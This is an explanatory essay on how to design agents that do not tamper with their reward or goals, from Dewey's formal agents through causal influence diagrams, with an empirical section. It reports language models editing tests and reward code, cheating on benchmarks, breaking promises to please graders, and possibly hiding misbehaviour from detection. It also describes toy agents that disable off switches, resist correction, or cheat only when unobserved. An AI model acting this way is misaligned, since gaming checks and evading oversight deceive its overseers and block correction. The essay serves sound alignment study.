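# How to design an agent that does not tamper with its own goal: formal work from Dewey's observation-utility agents (2011) to causal diagrams of reward tampering (2021)

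## Why would an agent tamper with its own reward?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent alters the process that scores its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI to which the idea belongs, a system receives a number, its reward, as a measure of how well it is doing. An agent that can access the process that computes this number may raise it directly and leave the task undone. The older name for this, wireheading, comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively.

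A small body of formal work since 2011 addresses how to design agents that have no motive to tamper with their reward. It began with Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agents, which score possible futures using their current goal. By 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues were using causal influence diagrams, graphs of what an agent can affect and what it knows, to identify which designs give an agent that motive.

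In the theory, an agent acts, receives an observation from its surroundings, and acts again. Its interaction history is the full sequence of its actions and observations so far. For example, a robot might clean a kitchen every day. Each evening the owner looks at the floor and enters a mark from 0 to 10 in a phone app, which sends the mark to the robot. The cleaning is the robot's action. Its observation is what its camera shows together with the mark, and the mark is its reward.

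A utility function assigns each possible history, or each state of the world, a number for how good it is. Agents rarely know for certain what will follow from an action, so in the theory they maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. A reward maximiser is the special case in which a history's utility is the sum of its rewards.

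"Reinforcement learning" can mean the problem of choosing actions to collect the most reward, or a training method in which a program adjusts a system after each reward, making behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. A system can be trained this way without being an agent that tries to collect the most reward.

### Dewey's reward maximiser

Dewey's equation (1) describes an agent that does try to solve it:

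$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ is the agent's action in round $k$, $x_k$ is the observation it then receives, and $r_k$ is the reward contained in that observation. The interaction lasts $m$ rounds. The string $yx_{<k}$ is the history before round $k$, and $yx_{\le m}$ is a complete history of all $m$ rounds. $P$ is the probability of that complete history, given the history so far and the action under consideration. The complete history includes the agent's later actions, so the agent has to predict those too. The sum covers every way the remaining rounds could go, and "arg max" picks the action with the largest total.

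Equation (1) has no term for the kitchen. A clean floor counts only because it makes high marks more likely, and any other way of getting high marks counts just as much. Dewey's central argument is that people give rewards to make the agent serve their goals, but an agent built on equation (1) gains whenever it can get the rewards without serving those goals.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has 30 days and that honest cleaning earns an 8 each day, 240 in all. It could instead spend the first day trying to break into the app, which earns a 0 for that day. If the break-in works, the robot gives itself a 10 on each of the 29 days left. If the break-in fails, the robot goes back to cleaning with no further penalty. Under Equation (1), the break-in is the better choice if its chance of success exceeds 4/29, or about 14%. Over a year, the threshold drops to 4/364, or about 1%.

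Dewey held that more intelligence makes this worse. A clever robot will think of breaking into the app, which a dim one never would, and can also raise its own odds of getting in. It will clean better too, but the marks it earns by cleaning can't go above 10 and depend on an owner who may be hard to please. The argument no longer holds if the owner gives a 10 every evening, because the robot would then lose a day's marks by breaking in and gain nothing.

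Dewey thought that an agent would still be dangerous after it had begun awarding itself tens. It could lose future reward if the owner noticed and reset the app, or if the power failed. More energy, spare parts and protection each make that reward a little safer, so equation (1) still favours acquiring them. People who want the same resources, or want their robot back, then become obstacles to the agent.

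Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of the first step. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent discounts each later round by a factor $\gamma < 1$. They also assume that one action, available everywhere, always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ in expectation. Tampering forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any behaviour can earn. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. Tampering gives up no reward, always succeeds and is always available, and none of this was true of the robot's break-in.

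### Demski's easy and hard problems

In 2017 Abram Demski asked more generally how to build a stable pointer to value, a way for an agent to refer to what people value that gives the agent no motive to corrupt what it refers to.

Demski's diagnosis borrows the philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Boston is a city" uses the name, while "'Boston' has six letters" mentions it. If a box containing a good utility function sends rewards to the agent of equation (1), the agent predicts the box's output and tries to make that number large. Its target is "the output of the box", whatever the box contains, so it has a reason to replace the function with one that outputs larger numbers. A different agent could use the function in the box to judge the futures it imagines, including the one in which it replaces that function. The current function would give that future a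 low score because the floor would be dirty.

Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. It is easy because someone can write down the utility function and the agent can use it directly, as an observation-utility agent is built to do.

In the hard problem, the values are in people's heads and nobody can write them down. The robot can carry only a description that refers to the owner's idea of a good kitchen, such as "whatever the owner wants", so it now has a reason to tamper with the owner instead of the box. Persuading the owner to enjoy a sticky floor would make the description much easier to satisfy. Dewey's value learners, which treat their history as evidence about an unknown utility function, were an early attempt at this case.

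Demski and Garrabrant (2019) returned to the problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it acts on. Traditional models place the agent outside its environment, where it could never tamper with its own reward.

### Does training produce a reward maximiser?

So far, the reward maximiser is defined only by equation (1). Dewey took reinforcement learning to produce such agents by definition. Alex Turner objected to this way of talking in comments on Demski's post, and argued the point at length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

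Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Our robot would be one if it preferred a mark of 10 and a filthy floor to a clean floor and no mark. Turner sees little reason to expect training to produce such an agent, because reward in training is a mechanical event that strengthens some of the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and grip when the button is pressed, so the training strengthens habits concerned with those things. Later the robot may learn, correctly, that the button changes its network. It still has no reason to press the button, because its training has not strengthened the pursuit of button presses. If it cares about trash, it can also foresee that a button-pressing successor would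 leave the trash lying about.

Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with high reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If the agent gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for fitness. Some theorems guarantee convergence on a reward-maximising policy, but their conditions amount to trying everything, and a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

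I think Dewey's argument survives this with a smaller scope.

The argument holds for agents that choose by equation (1), and Turner agrees that AIXI, an idealised agent of that form, would wirehead. It does not hold by definition for trained systems, because whether training produces reward maximisers is an empirical question. Turner's claim covers only methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning through a model of the world, and Turner allows that trained agents may care about reward in a weak, secondary way.

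Demski conceded the point about wording but still worried that if a system aiming at the reward channel arose, no feedback from that channel could count against it, because it would do whatever the channel scores highly. A robot that aims at clean floors, by contrast, loses reward every time the owner misjudges a floor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a language model that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward, and that training has no way to penalise its reason for doing so.

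Turner argues that a system learns about trash long before it learns about reward channels. By the time it could aim at the channel, it already has other aims that give it reason not to tamper. This argument is reasonable for a robot that starts from nothing but weak for language models, which have read a great deal about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since stopped applying it to them.

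### What trained language models do

The term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours, only one of which is tampering. A model may exploit a badly written reward while leaving the tests unchanged, for instance by hard-coding the answers to the tests it can see. Or it may tamper with the process that produces the reward by editing the tests, the grader or the reward code.

Anthropic's "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), the best-known early experiment on tampering, trained language models on a sequence of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them access to their own reward code. Some models rewrote the code without being trained to, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They did so in fewer than one in a hundred trials, but retraining them not to game the earlier tasks did not remove the behaviour. The sequence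 of tasks was artificial, and ordinary training may never produce the same result.

Africa and Ting tested the extreme case, in which a model sets its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward. In another the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. When Llama summarised news stories, its self-graded reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Models whose grades had no effect on reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for those whose grades counted. Dewey's and Turner's arguments both predict this difference. On Turner's account, high grades were followed by high reward, so training made high grades more common without the model needing a plan to take control of its reward.

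*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a better experiment because it lets models choose whether to cheat. It gave them an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks the answer in another, and they could edit both. Training rewarded passing the test, while the researchers separately recorded whether the answer was right. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle, even though they could have edited the test throughout.

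The researchers then repeated the training after first showing models about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Several models that had behaved well now learned to cheat, though Llama3.1-8B still did not. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, almost always by overwriting the test so that it would pass anything, which is plainly tampering. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no such examples, cheated about 60% of the time by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. This is harder to classify because the model changed the problem but left the test intact.

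These results partly support both Turner and Demski. As Turner would expect, most of the models did not start tampering merely because they had the opportunity. But once a model had learned to tamper, the reward channel reinforced the tampering while correct answers became rarer, which is a small-scale version of Demski's worry.

Larger models tamper without any special preparation. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so the models could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On simpler, single-file problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

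The totals count both tampering and exploitation. On the contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the test files, in over 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and often wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and flag the task for a human, which helped most with OpenAI's models and cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

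That drop is hard to explain if the agent values passing tests above everything else. But GPT-5 may have guessed that its graders wanted it to flag the fault. Behaviour alone cannot show whether it did, and Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed their experiment to get around this problem.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. When the model was a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time,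 compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

No model altered a grader here, so this is evidence about models' aims, not about tampering. It is some evidence against the view that reward will remain a minor motive, because the grader's influence on o3 grew during reinforcement learning, though the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the others. Training in reward hacking had a similar effect on the open model gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further end.

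More recent models have cheated outside experiments designed to provoke cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard set-up. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In the examples METR describes, the model stole answers but did not alter the scoring.

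This evidence gives mixed support to Dewey's claim that intelligence makes matters worse. More capable models generally cheated more on the impossible coding tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat on hacking exercises at least some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

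OpenAI has since reported a sharp improvement on a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. METR had already said that a marked fall in such misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection. A model that sought its grader's approval, and knew that the grader was looking for cheating, would also show no failures.

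## Does an agent that judges the future by its present goal leave that goal alone?

Dewey's observation-utility agent differs from the reward maximiser of equation (1) in one term. Where the reward maximiser adds up rewards, this agent applies a utility function $U$ to the whole interaction history:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} U(yx_{\le m})\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

This is Dewey's equation (2). Suppose $U$ gives the kitchen robot one point for each day, out of 30, that the history shows a clean floor. Breaking into the owner's app now gains nothing, because $U$ does not depend on the marks. But the robot might rewrite $U$ so that any history gets the top score. Dewey answered this in a footnote, much as Demski later did with the box. The agent judges the rewrite by its current $U$, which gives honest cleaning 30 points and the rewrite close to 0.

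The rewrite scores low because the robot predicts that it will stop cleaning afterward. It has to make some prediction of this kind because $P$ covers its own later actions. If it instead assumes that it will go on cleaning whatever happens to $U$, both plans score 30 and it has no reason to prefer either. Much of the later theory depends on which of these assumptions the agent makes.

The idea is older than Dewey's paper. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof uses the present utility function, so a switch to an easier goal fails the test. But Schmidhuber's typical utility function is expected future reward, and the reward arrives as an input. A Gödel machine built that way would keep its goal of maximising reward, so it would still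 gain by seizing the source of the reward.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent of this general kind will not modify itself. In Hibbard's set-up, a policy $\pi$ takes the history $h$ and returns two things: the next action $a'$, and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will follow from then on. An agent that leaves itself alone returns its own policy every time. The value of a policy is

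$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $u$ is the present utility function, $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step, and $v(\pi', ha')$ averages over the observations that might follow the action. The agent's policy $\pi^*$ picks the action and successor with the highest value at every history.

Proposition 4 states that $\pi^*$ always picks itself as successor if the discount is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

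The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history $h$ the agent takes action $a'$ and switches to a different policy $\pi'$. Because it switches only for a strict gain, $\pi'$ must be worth more after $a'$ than $\pi^*$. Both values are averages over the next observation, so $\pi'$ must be worth more after at least one observation. Let $h'$ be the history up to and including that observation. The utility $u(h')$ is the same under either policy, so the advantage of $\pi'$ must come from the action and successor it picks at $h'$. But $\pi^*$ already picks the best action and successor at every history, so $\pi'$ cannot do better.

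### Three ways of valuing the future

The third condition matters a lot because it requires an indifferent agent to stay as it is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) did without it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, without penalty.

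Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the top score.

Everitt and colleagues compared three ways such an agent might value its options. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function and predicts its future moves as if its policy will never change. A realistic agent also scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts each move from the policy it will have at that step.

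An example with invented numbers shows the difference. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose good chess earns 0.6 a step, worth 6 in total, and an agent whose utility function is "return 1" plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step. The hedonistic agent values switching to "return 1" at 10, so it switches. The ignorant agent predicts good chess either way, so it values both options at 6. The realistic agent predicts that switching would lead to one good move followed by careless play. That is worth $0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5$, less than the 6 from continuing to play well, so it keeps its utility function.

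The paper has a theorem for each case. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always switches to a utility function that returns 1, whatever else it does in the world. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score. By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and not modifying itself, so it may wreck its own circuits by accident. By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies whose actions are just as good by its original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one of them lowers the expected total utility.

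Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, and Theorem 16 extends this to every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. The stronger result matters because Hibbard's also holds for ignorant agents, and only the rule against changes that bring no benefit stops those agents from modifying themselves.

Theorem 16 covers only changes to the utility function. The chess agent's utility is still the latest reward, so the agent may rig the chess program to send it rewards of 1, which is a problem of false inputs. The theorem also applies whether the goal is good or bad. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that if the designers got the first utility function wrong, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to fix it.

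The theorem also needs an agent that optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent may settle for something slightly worse than the best, by at most $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

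which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent could lose everything by step 67. Discounting explains why: a disaster 66 steps away counts for less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept a change that leads to it.

An error in the utility function is less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers, and it does not grow over time. These results are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decay like this. But no real system optimises perfectly, so the guarantee in Theorem 16 does not apply to real systems.

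### Causal influence diagrams

The 2016 theorems apply to agents that can rewrite themselves at will. A designer usually wants to know which parts of a particular system the agent has a reason to interfere with. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed causal influence diagrams for this purpose.

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the utilities it tries to maximise, and round nodes are everything else. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means the node at the arrow's start can affect the one at its end. An arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. The later paper on reward tampering draws these arrows into squares dotted.

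For the original kitchen robot, one arrow runs from the robot's action to the floor and another from the floor to the mark. If the robot can break into the app, a second path runs from its action through the app to the mark. Both paths are directed, meaning that one can follow the arrows forwards from the decision (the action) to the utility (the mark).

An instrumental goal is something that the agent can bring about and that in turn raises its reward. A variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. *Agent Incentives* makes this precise for diagrams with a single decision $D$. Take a variable $X$, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else follows the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under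 every optimal policy, this substitution can change expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \text{what the agent knows}] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid \text{what the agent knows}]$$

If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility, the two sides are always equal, because either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues proved that some set of probabilities fitting the diagram makes the two sides differ. But the actual system may have other probabilities. For example, the app might reject every false mark, and the arrows would be the same. A designer can therefore use a diagram to rule out an instrumental goal, but not to prove that the agent has one. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, and a forgotten arrow can make a dangerous design look safe.

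The paper applies the method to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's opinions more predictable. The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. This removes the path from posts to utility through changed opinions, provided the model does not already reflect the effect of earlier posts.

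### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) extend this kind of analysis to agents that make a series of decisions while their reward function may change. They distinguish the intended reward function, which the designers want, from the implemented one, which is running. Designers rely on conditions to make the two match, such as the agent not altering the code or avoiding feedback. The agent commits reward-function tampering when it influences the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions.

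Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes one diamond and two rocks around. At each step its reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the parameters start with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both. Stepping on either of two other tiles flips one parameter. The agent tampers if it walks around the user or steps on either of those two tiles.

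A standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, each computed by the reward function in place at the time. It therefore sets the reward parameters for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. It can do this by visiting the user, which makes diamonds worth +1, and then stepping on the rock tile, which makes rocks worth +1 again.

A current-reward-function agent scores all its predicted futures with the reward function in place when it chooses. At step $k$ it replaces $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ with $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$. This applies Dewey's idea to a reward function that other people can also change. If the function changes, the agent may undo its own work, for example by spending the afternoon removing the rocks it brought in that morning. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency.

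A TI-considering agent takes this into account when it plans. It foresees that a corrected self would throw out its rocks, so it avoids the user and both parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions. It does not avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers the diamond.

The table shows what each agent receives per step when it has finished, assuming that everything it wants fits in the goal area.

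| Agent | Diamonds and rocks gathered | Reward the agent sees | Reward by the user's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that does what the user wants sees the least reward. The TI-considering agent leaves the parameter tiles alone but still tampers by walking round the user. It does even worse than the standard agent by the user's rule, because it protects a mistaken goal from correction.

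The TI-ignoring agent's success depends partly on the layout. Like the TI-considering agent, it sets out to fetch rocks. But a wall blocks one side of its starting tile and the user is directly below, so the shortest path to the rocks goes through the user, and walking around would take two extra moves. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks, because it has no motive to either resist or seek correction. An agent that plans for updates to its goal could have a reason to seek out the user.

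### Three claims and their assumptions

Everitt and colleagues conclude from the diagrams that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1), because a path runs from its first action, through the reward function at the next step, to the reward. The exception is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

A TI-considering agent's reward function at the next step affects what the agent will do then, which affects the world and so the score under its present reward function. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2).

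Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The agent plans as if later reward functions will not affect its later actions, so no causal path runs from its actions through those functions to the reward. The claim needs only two of the assumptions, that the reward function is private and that it is state-based.

A private function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function, because the agent may then rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

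The function must also be uninformative, meaning it carries no information about how the world will behave. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may make the change to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe the later functions.

A state-based reward function scores the state of the world, regardless of what the reward function itself will be. By contrast, a robot that earned a point each day for running the manufacturer's newest reward function would have a direct reason to change its function, even when judging by its present one.

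Everitt and colleagues concede that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. Even where they do, Claim 3 rules out only a motive for tampering, so the TI-ignoring agent could still step on a parameter tile that happened to be on its route.

### From "ignorant" to "TI-ignoring"

The TI-ignoring agent plans like the ignorant agent of 2016, in that both score the future with the present function and assume that the present policy will continue. Everitt and his co-authors treated this as a fault in 2016, but in 2021 he and a partly different group recommended it for agents that people need to correct.

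The assumption about the goal changed between the 2016 and 2021 papers. The 2016 paper measures an agent's performance by its original utility function and assumes that function is right. Any change to it can then only do harm, so an agent that doesn't care about such changes is a liability. The 2021 paper allows for the implemented function to be wrong. When it is, the user has good reason to change it, and the agent's indifference lets the user do so.

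An agent that ignores changes to itself still will not guard its reward function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice open. TI-considering planning suits a designer who cares most about protecting the function from accidents, while TI-ignoring planning suits one who wants to be able to change it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested a closely related case, in which something replaces the agent's chosen action with another, as an off switch does. They compared four learning algorithms that differ mainly in how they judge what will follow an action.

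Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, whether or not anyone will let it. Virtual Sarsa assumes the agent will take the action its own policy picks. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, after any interference. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, looks for policies that collect the most total reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the values that would be correct if nobody ever interfered, as long as they keep trying every action in every state. They then ran all four algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gave a small reward but made its later moves erratic.

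Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. None of the four got both right, and the agents that accepted interruption also failed to protect themselves, which supports the 2016 worry about self-damage.

A designer can separate the two cases by deciding in advance which changes the agent should notice. If Q-learning records the move the agent intended rather than the one it made, it treats drunkenness as part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to avoid the bottle.

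The difference depends on whether the algorithm's estimates include the interference. An earlier study by Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa contradicts that explanation because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

A further test added a supervisor that the agents could fool. Each agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and got the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real task, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the agent cheated in that simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3.

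The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and cheat in reality, which works out to an average of 2.7 per episode, compared with 1.8 for behaving well in both. Empirical Sarsa predicted that the supervisor would stop it in reality, so it chose the simulation and cheated there, averaging 0.6. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and cheated everywhere. They averaged −2.6 because the supervisor caught them every time they reached the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents are preferable because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

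## What stops an agent from fooling its own sensors?

The kitchen robot with a fixed utility function has no reason to rewrite that function, but it could still tape a photo of a clean floor over its camera. Its $U$ counts clean floors in the history, which shows the floor only as the camera recorded it. If actually cleaning the floor succeeds on 27 days out of 30, it earns 27 points, while the photo earns 30. The robot would choose the photo using its present $U$, so keeping the goal fixed does not prevent this.

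### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the problem a general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a short program $d$ for the box. If the world produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know about the box at first, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

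They asked which of four agents would use it. The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if it does. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so this option is worth at least $P$. Honest behaviour earns $r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not, so it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent is therefore certain to use the box once

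$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is about 0.67, and for $r = 0.9$ it is about 0.91. The agent may switch at a much lower threshold, because the derivation assumes the lowest possible payoff from trying the box and the highest possible payoff from honest work. If honest work earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the threshold is 0.5. If the agent loses nothing by a failed attempt, any chance of success is enough to make it switch.

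A goal-seeking agent earns a single point when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose the box can display the goal after one step, while reaching the goal without the box takes four. Using the box is then worth at least $P/2$ and working without it at most $1/16$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $1/8$. A prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It also uses the box, which it can program to produce a fully predictable sequence.

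Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior probability of all the environments that fit its history $h$, so it gains by ruling environments out. The agent programs the box's output itself, so watching that output tells it nothing about the world outside, and every environment that contains a box still fits. To rule out more of them, the agent needs observations that the box has not altered. Ring and Orseau argue only that an optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally.

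Hibbard objected that this utility function is too specialised for most of what people want from AI. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to clean a kitchen floor.

Dewey warned that an agent stays dangerous after seizing its reward, and the same is true of an agent that uses the delusion box. Ring and Orseau also studied a set-up in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program. In the simple case they analysed, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can change its reward without changing its other observations, so it can keep watching for threats. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace what it sees, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

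### Can the utility function detect tampering?

Dewey's answer was to define $U$ over the whole history, including the agent's actions. A history in which the robot covers its lens and then sees 30 spotless floors differs from one in which it mops. A well-designed $U$ would detect the tampering and discount the observations that follow.

Such a $U$ would be hard to write. The history is a list of motor commands and camera images, and the designer would have to specify how to infer from it what happened to the lens. The specification would have to cover every way of corrupting the camera, including ways the designer never thought of. If a child taped up the photo while the robot was switched off, the robot's actions would contain no trace of it. In effect, the designer has to build a theory of how the world produces the observations into $U$ before the robot has learned anything.

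### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard proposed a two-step method in which the agent first learns this theory for itself and then applies its utility function to the theory instead of to the observations.

First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history $h$. It picks the program $q_0$ that maximises $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, the probability that $q$ would produce the history multiplied by a prior that favours short programs. No known algorithm finds the best program, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

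Second, the agent computes utility over the model's hidden states. Hibbard's equation (4) is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, such as whether the floor was clean each day. The agent cannot observe $z$ directly, so it weights the utility of each possible history by its probability under the model. In the model, a photo over the lens changes the camera image but leaves the floor dirty. The photo therefore adds no utility, and it stops the robot from seeing where to mop. Hibbard compares this to a person who watches a film and learns the story without believing that it is happening.

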